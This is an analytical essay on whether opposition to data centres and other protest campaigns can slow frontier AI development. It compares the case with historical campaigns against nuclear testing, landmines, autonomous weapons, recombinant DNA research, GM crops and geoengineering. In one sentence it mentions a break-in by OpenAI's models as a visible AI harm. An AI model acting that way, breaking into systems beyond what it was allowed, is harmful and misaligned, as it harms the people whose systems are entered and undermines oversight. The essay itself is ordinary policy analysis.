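The share of planned capacity that opponents have stopped depends heavily on what counts as planned. Cancellations in 2025 removed at least 4.7 gigawatts, according to CRE Daily's *Data Center Cancellations Spike on Local Pushback*. That is 39% of the roughly 12 gigawatts that the data firm Sightline Climate expected to open in the United States in 2026, but less than 0.5% of the more than 1,000 gigawatts for which developers and other large users have requested grid connections.

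The first percentage overstates the effect because many of the cancelled projects would have opened after 2026, while the second understates it because developers will never build most of what they have requested. In Texas alone, requests came to nearly five times the record demand on the state's grid.

Opponents blocked or delayed $156 billion of data centre projects in 2025. This total is hard to compare with annual investment, because developers spread a project's cost over several years and some of the projects were only delayed. It equals about 20% of the $785 billion that Moody's, a credit rating agency, expects six large US data centre companies to invest in 2026.

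Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reported Sightline's estimate that up to half of the world's projects due to open in 2026 could be late because of power and equipment shortages as well as opposition. Knuhtsen and colleagues reply that such estimates rely on unrealistic announcements. Over six months in which opposition reached a record, they changed their forecast of North American capacity at the end of 2026 by about 1% for data centres that the largest technology companies build themselves, and by less than 5% for those that these companies rent. SemiAnalysis sells this forecast and so has an interest in defending it, but Industrial Info Resources' *U.S. Data Center Construction Starts Still Soaring* also describes a construction boom.

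This is good evidence that opposition has barely affected the computing power available in 2026, but much weaker evidence about 2029. It can take more than four years from buying land to opening a data centre, and developers had sites for most of those due in 2026 long before the protests spread. If opposition does reduce capacity, most of the reduction should come later.

The effect of losing a site also depends on what else is scarce. Suppose a company has enough chips to fill ten data centres and permission to build twelve. It could lose two sites and still use all its chips, but losing a third would reduce its computing power by a tenth. In May 2026 Moody's thought chip shortages were a more serious near-term limit than local opposition, so many companies probably had sites to spare.

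Electricity supply also tightly limits data centre construction. Knuhtsen and colleagues report waits of seven to ten years for a grid connection in several metropolitan areas. Companies increasingly avoid the wait by generating power on site, but that gives opponents a pipeline and an air permit to fight, as Project Jupiter shows. Opposition and power shortages can therefore make each other worse.

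Money is less of a constraint for the largest companies, which issued around $240 billion of debt between September 2025 and May 2026. Fortune reported in May that the three biggest had also committed to $379 billion of leases that had not yet begun. Those leases are based on particular sites opening on schedule, so delays could become expensive. Smaller developers often announce projects before they have any financing, and their projects are among the easiest to stop.

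Even if computing power became scarcer, companies could choose to keep training frontier models at the same speed and instead raise prices or limit use for customers.

### Whether campaigners for slower AI should join

Local fights over data centres offer small groups campaigning to slow AI many potential allies. One petition against a data centre in Tennessee got more than 500,000 signatures. Cohen (2026), in *2028 Democratic Hopefuls Take on Data Centers*, argues that the issue can unite conservative and liberal areas, and rural and urban ones. Cohen wants Democrats to benefit, but a campaign to slow AI needs the same range of support. Messages about environmental harm also performed best in Social Change Lab's experiment on willingness to act.

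Data centres are easier to monitor than AI research. SemiAnalysis tracks their construction by satellite, but outsiders can't see which models a company is training inside them. A limit on new computing capacity would therefore be easier to enforce than a ban on training certain models, though it would become less effective as companies learned to do more with the computers they already had.

The main argument against safety groups joining local campaigns is that companies can satisfy many residents without slowing AI development. Microsoft put $31 million into a water reuse plant in Quincy, Washington, and leases it back to the city for $10 a year. The GRID Act would address complaints about bills by changing who pays for the power. A safety group that had spent two years campaigning about water and electricity could then lose most of its allies.

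A campaign group could also lose credibility with residents, who may feel used if they learn that its leaders mainly fear humans losing control of AI. Blocking American data centres might move construction to countries with weaker oversight, although Data Center Watch has found similar opposition in Europe, Australia and South Africa.

If a small group's only aim is to slow frontier AI, joining a dispute over one site is probably a poor use of its time, since the developer may have another site ready. State and national moratoriums are harder for developers to avoid. But most moratoriums so far are meant to last only until officials have studied the effects on power, water and land or written rules for them. PauseAI would need legislators to make the pause depend on whether AI is safe, and many of the residents who won the original moratorium might have no interest in that.

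## Earlier campaigns against weapons and technologies

Campaigners have tried to stop or slow new technologies since the first atomic bombs. Historians have had decades to read the letters and private papers of officials involved in the older campaigns, while most such records about AI are still closed. The older campaigns are a useful guide to what a campaign to slow AI could achieve, as long as the comparison includes some that failed.

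### Nuclear testing

In March 1954, fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific contaminated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon. Japanese women then started a petition against nuclear weapons that 32 million people eventually signed, according to *The Power of Protest*. Fallout reached people who lived far from any war, and scientists could measure it in milk and in children's teeth.

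The American chemist Linus Pauling responded to this alarm with a short petition, *An Appeal by Scientists to the Governments and People of the World*, which urged governments to agree to stop testing nuclear bombs. It warned that every test damaged people's health and would lead to more children with serious birth defects. It also argued that an agreement was feasible while only three powers had the bomb. Pauling had more than 2,000 favourable replies within ten days of drafting the appeal and published it in June 1957, according to the National Library of Medicine. President Eisenhower complained about scientists who strayed outside their own field. In January 1958 Pauling took the petition to the United Nations with 9,235 scientists' signatures. *Nuclear Protest Movements* gives a later total of 11,000, from 49 countries.

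Kenneth Thimann, a Harvard biologist who signed the petition, said that breaches by any country "could be readily observed", according to The Harvard Crimson's *University Professors Sign Petition Seeking End*.

The campaign had many members as well as famous supporters. The National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy, known as SANE, began in 1957 with a newspaper advertisement and grew to about 25,000 members. On 1 November 1961, an estimated 50,000 women in 60 US cities joined a one-day strike, an average of more than 800 per city (Robinson, 2021, *The Power of Women Strike for Peace*). The AI walkout of October 2026 took place in a similar number of places, apparently with far smaller crowds.

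The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1958 but started again in 1961. After the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, Norman Cousins, a magazine editor and co-chair of SANE, became an unofficial messenger between President Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. According to the historian Lawrence Wittner in *Looking Back*, Khrushchev had persuaded his colleagues to accept two or three inspections a year, thinking that would satisfy Kennedy, who then asked for more. In April 1963 Cousins spent six hours with Khrushchev and got him to treat the dispute as a misunderstanding. Cousins then suggested that Kennedy give a speech about peace, and wrote a draft that the president's speechwriter used. Kennedy gave the speech in June, negotiators agreed on a treaty in July, and the Senate approved it in September by 80 votes to 19.

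The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. It allowed underground tests, which were harder to tell apart from earthquakes and would have required inspections to ban. Governments therefore accepted the part of the campaigners' demand that was easiest to check and restricted their armed forces least. The United States carried out more tests after the treaty than before it. Public involvement also fell, as the historian Paul Boyer describes in *From Activism to Apathy*. Many activists believed the danger had passed, according to Peace Magazine's *How Disarmament Activists Saved the World from Nuclear War*.

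Wittner thinks Cousins played a critical part in the treaty, and the evidence is unusually good. Cousins' written proposal for the speech survives in the speechwriter's papers. Arthur Schlesinger, a White House aide, later wrote that the State Department would never have suggested such a speech on its own.

The effect of mass protest is harder to establish. Kennedy and Khrushchev had just come close to nuclear war and had their own reasons to want a treaty. Cousins also had access to a president and a pope, which few campaigners have. Wittner, who has been a peace activist and is sympathetic to the movement, argues that leading a large movement gave Cousins more influence. Even allowing for Wittner's sympathies, public alarm helps to explain why both governments chose to address fallout first.

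### The Nuclear Freeze

The Nuclear Freeze campaign of the 1980s called on the United States and the Soviet Union to simultaneously stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, with each side able to verify that the other had stopped. Some AI campaigners want a similar conditional pause, but from several companies instead of two governments.

On 12 June 1982 about a million people rallied in New York. That autumn voters backed a nuclear freeze in nine of the ten states where it was on the ballot, according to *Disarmament movement lessons from yesteryear* (Wittner, 2009), and some polls put public support at 80%. In May 1983 the House of Representatives passed a non-binding freeze resolution by 278 votes to 149, with an amendment that would have ended the freeze if arms reductions did not follow. The Senate rejected a similar measure. In 1984 Ronald Reagan, who opposed the freeze,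 won 49 states against a Democrat who supported it.

The superpowers never agreed to a freeze. Historians disagree about whether the campaign nevertheless pushed Reagan towards arms control. Wittner thinks it did, because Reagan had opposed every earlier nuclear treaty but in 1987 signed one that eliminated a whole class of missiles. In *Efficacy of AI Activism*, Harrison (2023) quotes Reagan privately telling his secretary of state in 1983 that if "arms control remains an issue", he might go to Moscow and propose abolishing nuclear weapons. This remark is better evidence of the campaign's influence than his friendly public statements about the protesters, because he had no public audience to please.

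Other historians emphasise Reagan himself. Paul Lettow argues that he had wanted to abolish nuclear weapons long before he became president. Beth Fischer dates his change of approach to late 1983, when a NATO exercise alarmed Soviet leaders and he became more worried about an accidental war. The 1987 treaty also depended on Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985 and made large concessions.

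Reagan first proposed eliminating the missiles in November 1981, before the New York rally and the ballots, so those events can't have caused the proposal. The enormous protests in western Europe that autumn might have caused it. The campaign probably made it politically riskier for Reagan to look uninterested in arms control, but he could respond with talks about reductions and never had to accept a freeze. AI executives can respond similarly by endorsing pacing and rejecting a pause.

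### Landmines

Six organisations founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in 1992, and more than a thousand eventually joined. They wanted governments to stop using, making, storing and trading anti-personnel mines. The International Committee of the Red Cross collected injury figures from field hospitals, and campaigners showed photographs of people who had lost limbs. Campaigners also cited studies suggesting that mines had little effect on who won a war.

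Campaigners against anti-personnel landmines first sought a ban through the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which makes decisions by consensus. In 1996 its members agreed only on weak restrictions. Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, then invited willing governments to write a treaty of their own. Only governments that supported a ban could vote, and a two-thirds majority was enough. In December 1997, 122 countries signed the treaty in Ottawa. The United States, Russia and China did not sign.

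Political scientists generally give the campaign much of the credit for the 1997 ban. Richard Price argued in 1998 that campaigners had changed how governments thought about mines, which armies had long regarded as ordinary defensive weapons. Governments could have banned mines decades earlier but had not tried, so they seem unlikely to have done so in 1997 without the campaign. But the Cold War was over, and most of the countries that signed hardly needed mines.

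After Russia invaded Ukraine, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided they might need mines along their borders, and all five have left the Mine Ban Treaty. *Advancing Humanitarian Disarmament* (2026), from Harvard Law School's Human Rights Clinic, offers campaigners strategies for what it calls "challenging times".

### Autonomous weapons

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition launched in 2013, modeled itself on the landmine campaign. It wants to ban weapons that can select and attack targets on their own, and aimed to do so before armies began using them widely.

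In July 2015, AI researchers signed the Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015), which called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control". The letter predicted that such weapons would be feasible within years and would become cheap enough for terrorists and dictators to buy. *Open letter on AI weapons* (Tegmark, 2015) reported more than 1,700 signatures from AI and robotics researchers at the launch and more than 11,000 from other people. A later count by the Future of Life Institute (2015) listed 2,981 researchers among 20,171 signers, including Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and the total eventually reached 34,378.

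Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the same UN convention that disappointed the landmine campaigners. Review conferences in 2016 and 2021 did not start treaty negotiations. Before the next review conference, in November 2026, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding agreement. The campaign Stop Killer Robots counts 98 states as supporters of such an agreement in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) describes the 98 more cautiously, as states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one.

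All 128 members of the convention had to agree. Farge (2026) reports in *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules. Løvold (2026) writes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that at about two in the morning on the last night of the talks, the text still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that would include "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected to both terms. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the mention of prohibitions was gone. Løvold works for a group that wants a treaty, but Farge also reports that negotiators spent hours that night arguing over a few words.

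Experts will draft a text in 2027 and 2028, and governments will then decide whether it should be binding. The Swiss chair called this a significant achievement. Max Tegmark complained that governments had only agreed to keep talking "for the 14th year", according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

Governments widely credit campaigners with putting autonomous weapons on the UN's agenda. But in 13 years the campaign has not won a treaty, partly because of its choice of forum. World Politics Review's *A Better Path to a Treaty Banning 'Killer Robots'* points out that the campaigns against landmines and cluster bombs each left the UN convention after one failed attempt, while this one stayed. Under the two-thirds rule used in the landmine talks, 98 votes out of 128 would have been enough to adopt a treaty.

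A different forum would not have solved every problem. Landmines and the injuries they cause are easy to recognise, but engineers can add autonomy to almost any weapon with software. An inspector looking at a drone can't easily tell whether a person or a program chooses its targets. Countries with major armies also expect autonomous weapons to help them win wars. A treaty without those countries might still make the weapons less respectable, but it would not bind the states most likely to build them.

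### The pause on gene splicing

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining genetic material from different organisms. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would put DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause tumours, into bacteria.

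Researchers in every country appear to have observed the pause. In February 1975 about 140 scientists, along with some lawyers and journalists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume if laboratories matched their precautions to the risk. Riskier experiments would need sealed facilities and bacteria too weak to survive outside them. The US National Institutes of Health turned these ideas into guidelines in 1976 and could withdraw funding from researchers who ignored them.

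The letter's influence is clearer than that of any protest, because the people who asked for the pause were leading figures in the small group that had to observe it. Most of them relied on public grants, and they had no products to sell yet. The pause was also short and did not restrict most of biology. AI developers were in a similar position when universities did most of the advanced research, but by the time of the 2023 pause letter, the leading developers were companies with investors and competitors.

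Asilomar gave the public little say. The historian Susan Wright has argued that the scientists kept control of the subject by treating it as a technical question of laboratory safety, which left out biological weapons and the ethics of altering living things. Groups that want citizens' assemblies on AI could make the same complaint about a slowdown laboratories arranged among themselves.

### Genetically modified crops

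Genetically modified crops reached Europe in 1996. Environmental and consumer groups, farmers and religious organisations wanted governments to stop approving them and shops to stop selling them. Between 1996 and 1999, public opposition rose from 46% to 65% in France and from 33% to 51% in Britain.

No GM crop had caused a disaster, but two other events made people more suspicious of official promises about food and biotechnology. In 1996, after years of assurances that beef was safe, the British government admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from infected meat. The following year scientists announced that they had cloned a sheep. Campaigners against GM crops also talked more about injustice than risk, according to Harrison, and aimed much of their anger at one company, Monsanto.

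Campaigners against GM food won over supermarkets and then governments. Between March 1998 and the spring of 1999, the main British supermarkets removed GM ingredients from their own-brand products. They competed fiercely for customers and gained little from GM food, so dropping it was safer than defending it. In June 1999, five EU countries, some with Green parties in government, announced that they would block new approvals until the EU had stricter rules on labelling and tracing. The EU approved no new GM crops or foods between late 1998 and May 2004.

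This freeze was to last until public oversight existed, much like the one Irreplaceable wants for AI. The EU passed the oversight rules and approvals resumed, but European farmers still grow only about 0.05% of the world's GM crops. Harrison, who studied this case in more depth than the others, is confident that protest made a crucial difference. The sociologist Rachel Schurman reached a similar conclusion in 2004, but emphasised that the food industry's structure had made it vulnerable to activists.

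The same crops and many of the same companies did far better in the United States, where opponents never won over the big food retailers or the federal regulators. In 2012 Californians voted down a proposal to label GM food, after companies spent about $46 million opposing it. By 2018 American farmers were growing more than 70 million hectares of GM crops. The European campaign kept GM crops out of one market but did not stop companies from developing them.

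### A cancelled geoengineering test

Harvard researchers planned an experiment called SCoPEx to study whether particles in the upper atmosphere could cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight. In 2021 they wanted to test their balloon in northern Sweden without releasing any particles. That February the Saami Council, which represents indigenous people in the region, joined Swedish environmental groups in a letter demanding that the researchers cancel the test. The letter warned of catastrophic consequences and argued that the promise of such technology might weaken efforts to cut emissions.

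About a month later, Harvard's advisory committee put the flight on hold. The flight never took place, and Harvard ended the project in 2024. Harrison thinks the letter was probably the main reason for the hold, largely because the hold came so soon after it. Timing alone is weak evidence, but there was no obvious technical failure or loss of funding at the time, and the committee's job included considering public opinion.

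SPICE, a similar British project, shows the risk of inferring a campaign's effect from timing alone. Its organisers postponed a test in September 2011 after bad publicity, and on the same day a campaign group published a letter against it, which more than 50 organisations eventually signed. The project's lead scientist later blamed the test's cancellation on a conflict of interest, because some engineers on the project had applied for a patent.

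A university can drop an experiment without losing customers, and it may be very reluctant to be seen overriding an indigenous people. Harrison concludes that protest has the most influence early in a technology's development, and that the best time for AI protests may have been the 2010s.

### How much difference protest made

Harrison estimated how far protest, which he defines broadly enough to include open letters, raised the chance of each of 11 outcomes.

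| Outcome | Estimated effect of protest, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Stronger UK climate policy, 2019 | 40–70 |
| Cancellation of SCoPEx | 30–60 |
| Europe's moratorium on GM crops | 30–50 |
| Reagan's shift on nuclear weapons | 20–40 |
| Cancellation of SPICE | 10–30 |
| Germany's phase-out of nuclear power | 10–30 |
| First national bans on CFCs, which damage the ozone layer | 5–25 |
| Kazakhstan giving up nuclear weapons | 5–15 |
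| Nuclear treaties after the Freeze campaign | 5–15 |
| Sweden abandoning its nuclear weapons programme | 1–15 |
| Stricter international rules on CFCs, 1990 | 1–10 |

These estimates are informed guesses. Harrison warns that he spent only two to five hours on each case and may have missed important factors. He also discloses that he has taken part in AI protests. Still, the estimates are modest. If the middle of each range is right, protest raised the expected number of these outcomes by only about 2.6 out of 11. The estimates for international agreements are among the lowest in the table, which matters because PauseAI wants a treaty.

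Harrison looked for cases in which somebody had restrained a technology and protesters had been involved, so he can't say how often protest fails. His estimates average about 23 points. If, for every outcome in the table, there were three similar campaigns that achieved nothing, the average across all of them would be about 6 points.

Several earlier campaigns failed, including those against autonomous weapons and American GM crops. In the late 1940s, atomic scientists and their allies pressed for international control of the bomb. They also failed, although some of the scientists were famous and two destroyed cities showed the danger. According to Wittner, officials were interested until the growing Cold War convinced them that restraint was impractical.

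Some of Harrison's comparisons with AI are also out of date. In 2023 he thought AI companies were probably lobbying less than the biotechnology industry had. That industry spent more than $140 million in the United States between 1998 and 2003. Leading the Future, the AI industry's main election network, says it raised that much in about eight months.

### Which conditions recur and whether AI meets them

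Five conditions come up repeatedly in these histories. The table shows roughly how far each campaign met them.

| Campaign | Visible harm | Allies with power to act | Narrow, checkable demand | Weak commercial or military stakes | Buyer or regulator who could refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear testing | Yes | Yes | Yes, above ground | Partly | No |
| Nuclear Freeze | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Partly |
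| Landmines | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, for most signatories | Yes |
| Autonomous weapons | Partly | No | No | No | No |
| Recombinant DNA | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| GM crops in Europe | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| SCoPEx | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Slowing frontier AI | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Partly |

Seven cases are too few to show which conditions a campaign needs, and someone else might fill in some of the cells differently. But every campaign that got most of what it asked for had a narrow demand, and people could check whether it was met. A visible harm was less important than one might expect, since three campaigns succeeded without one.

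AI has caused some visible harm, including the break-in by OpenAI's models that helped change Dario Amodei's mind about a slowdown. But nobody has seen humans lose control of a superintelligent system, which is what the strictest campaigners fear most. A nuclear test ban would also directly reduce the harm from fallout, whereas a government can protect teenagers from chatbots without slowing the development of new models. The European GM campaign suggests that a scandal in a related field could be enough to change opinion, though campaigners can't plan for one.

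The campaign to slow AI has unusual allies in the heads of several leading AI companies, who have publicly agreed that development should slow down. Monsanto, by contrast, never asked for fewer GM crops. Dozens of British parliamentarians also want a ban on superintelligence. But no head of government or foreign minister has championed the campaign as Kennedy did the test ban or Axworthy the ban on landmines. The agreement that Andy Burnham plans to seek would not limit AI development, and few of the Democrats who take over Congress in January 2027 have endorsed a pause.

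A foreign minister who championed an AI treaty, as Canada's Lloyd Axworthy did for landmines, would have a harder job. The landmine treaty did much good without the United States, Russia and China because its members had mines to destroy. A treaty to slow frontier AI that left out the United States and China would leave out nearly all the companies it was meant to slow.

A moratorium on building data centres is a narrow demand that can be checked. A compulsory wait between finishing a model and using it for research is also narrow, but inspectors would need access to the company's records. A ban on superintelligence is broader and much harder to check, because nobody has agreed on a test for it and researchers can improve AI with better methods that leave no trace outside the laboratory. The history of the nuclear test ban suggests that governments may accept the part they can verify and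 let the rest continue out of sight. For AI, that could mean a limit on large training runs while companies keep looking for ways to do more with smaller ones.

Of these tests, AI most clearly fails the one that requires opponents to have little at stake. Technology companies are investing hundreds of billions of dollars a year in data centres, and the American and Chinese governments both regard AI as important to their military strength. Harrison argues that such interests are not always decisive, citing examples such as Germany, which phased out nuclear power although its energy companies stood to lose billions. But Germany could buy electricity from elsewhere and did not think it was giving a rival a military advantage. Europe's campaign against GM food is more encouraging because it beat an industry with a lot of money at stake, but it did so through supermarkets that had little to lose.

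AI has no obvious equivalent of those supermarkets. Businesses buy AI because they expect it to save them money, and a company that refused to use it might fall behind competitors. Public bodies have more scope to refuse. Local governments can turn down data centres, and the EU and the US government can keep models off the market, but these powers apply only to a site or a finished product. While a model is being developed, its developer's most important suppliers are the very few companies that make advanced chips. They profit from faster development and are unlikely to limit sales on their own, but a government that wanted to slow AI could order them to.
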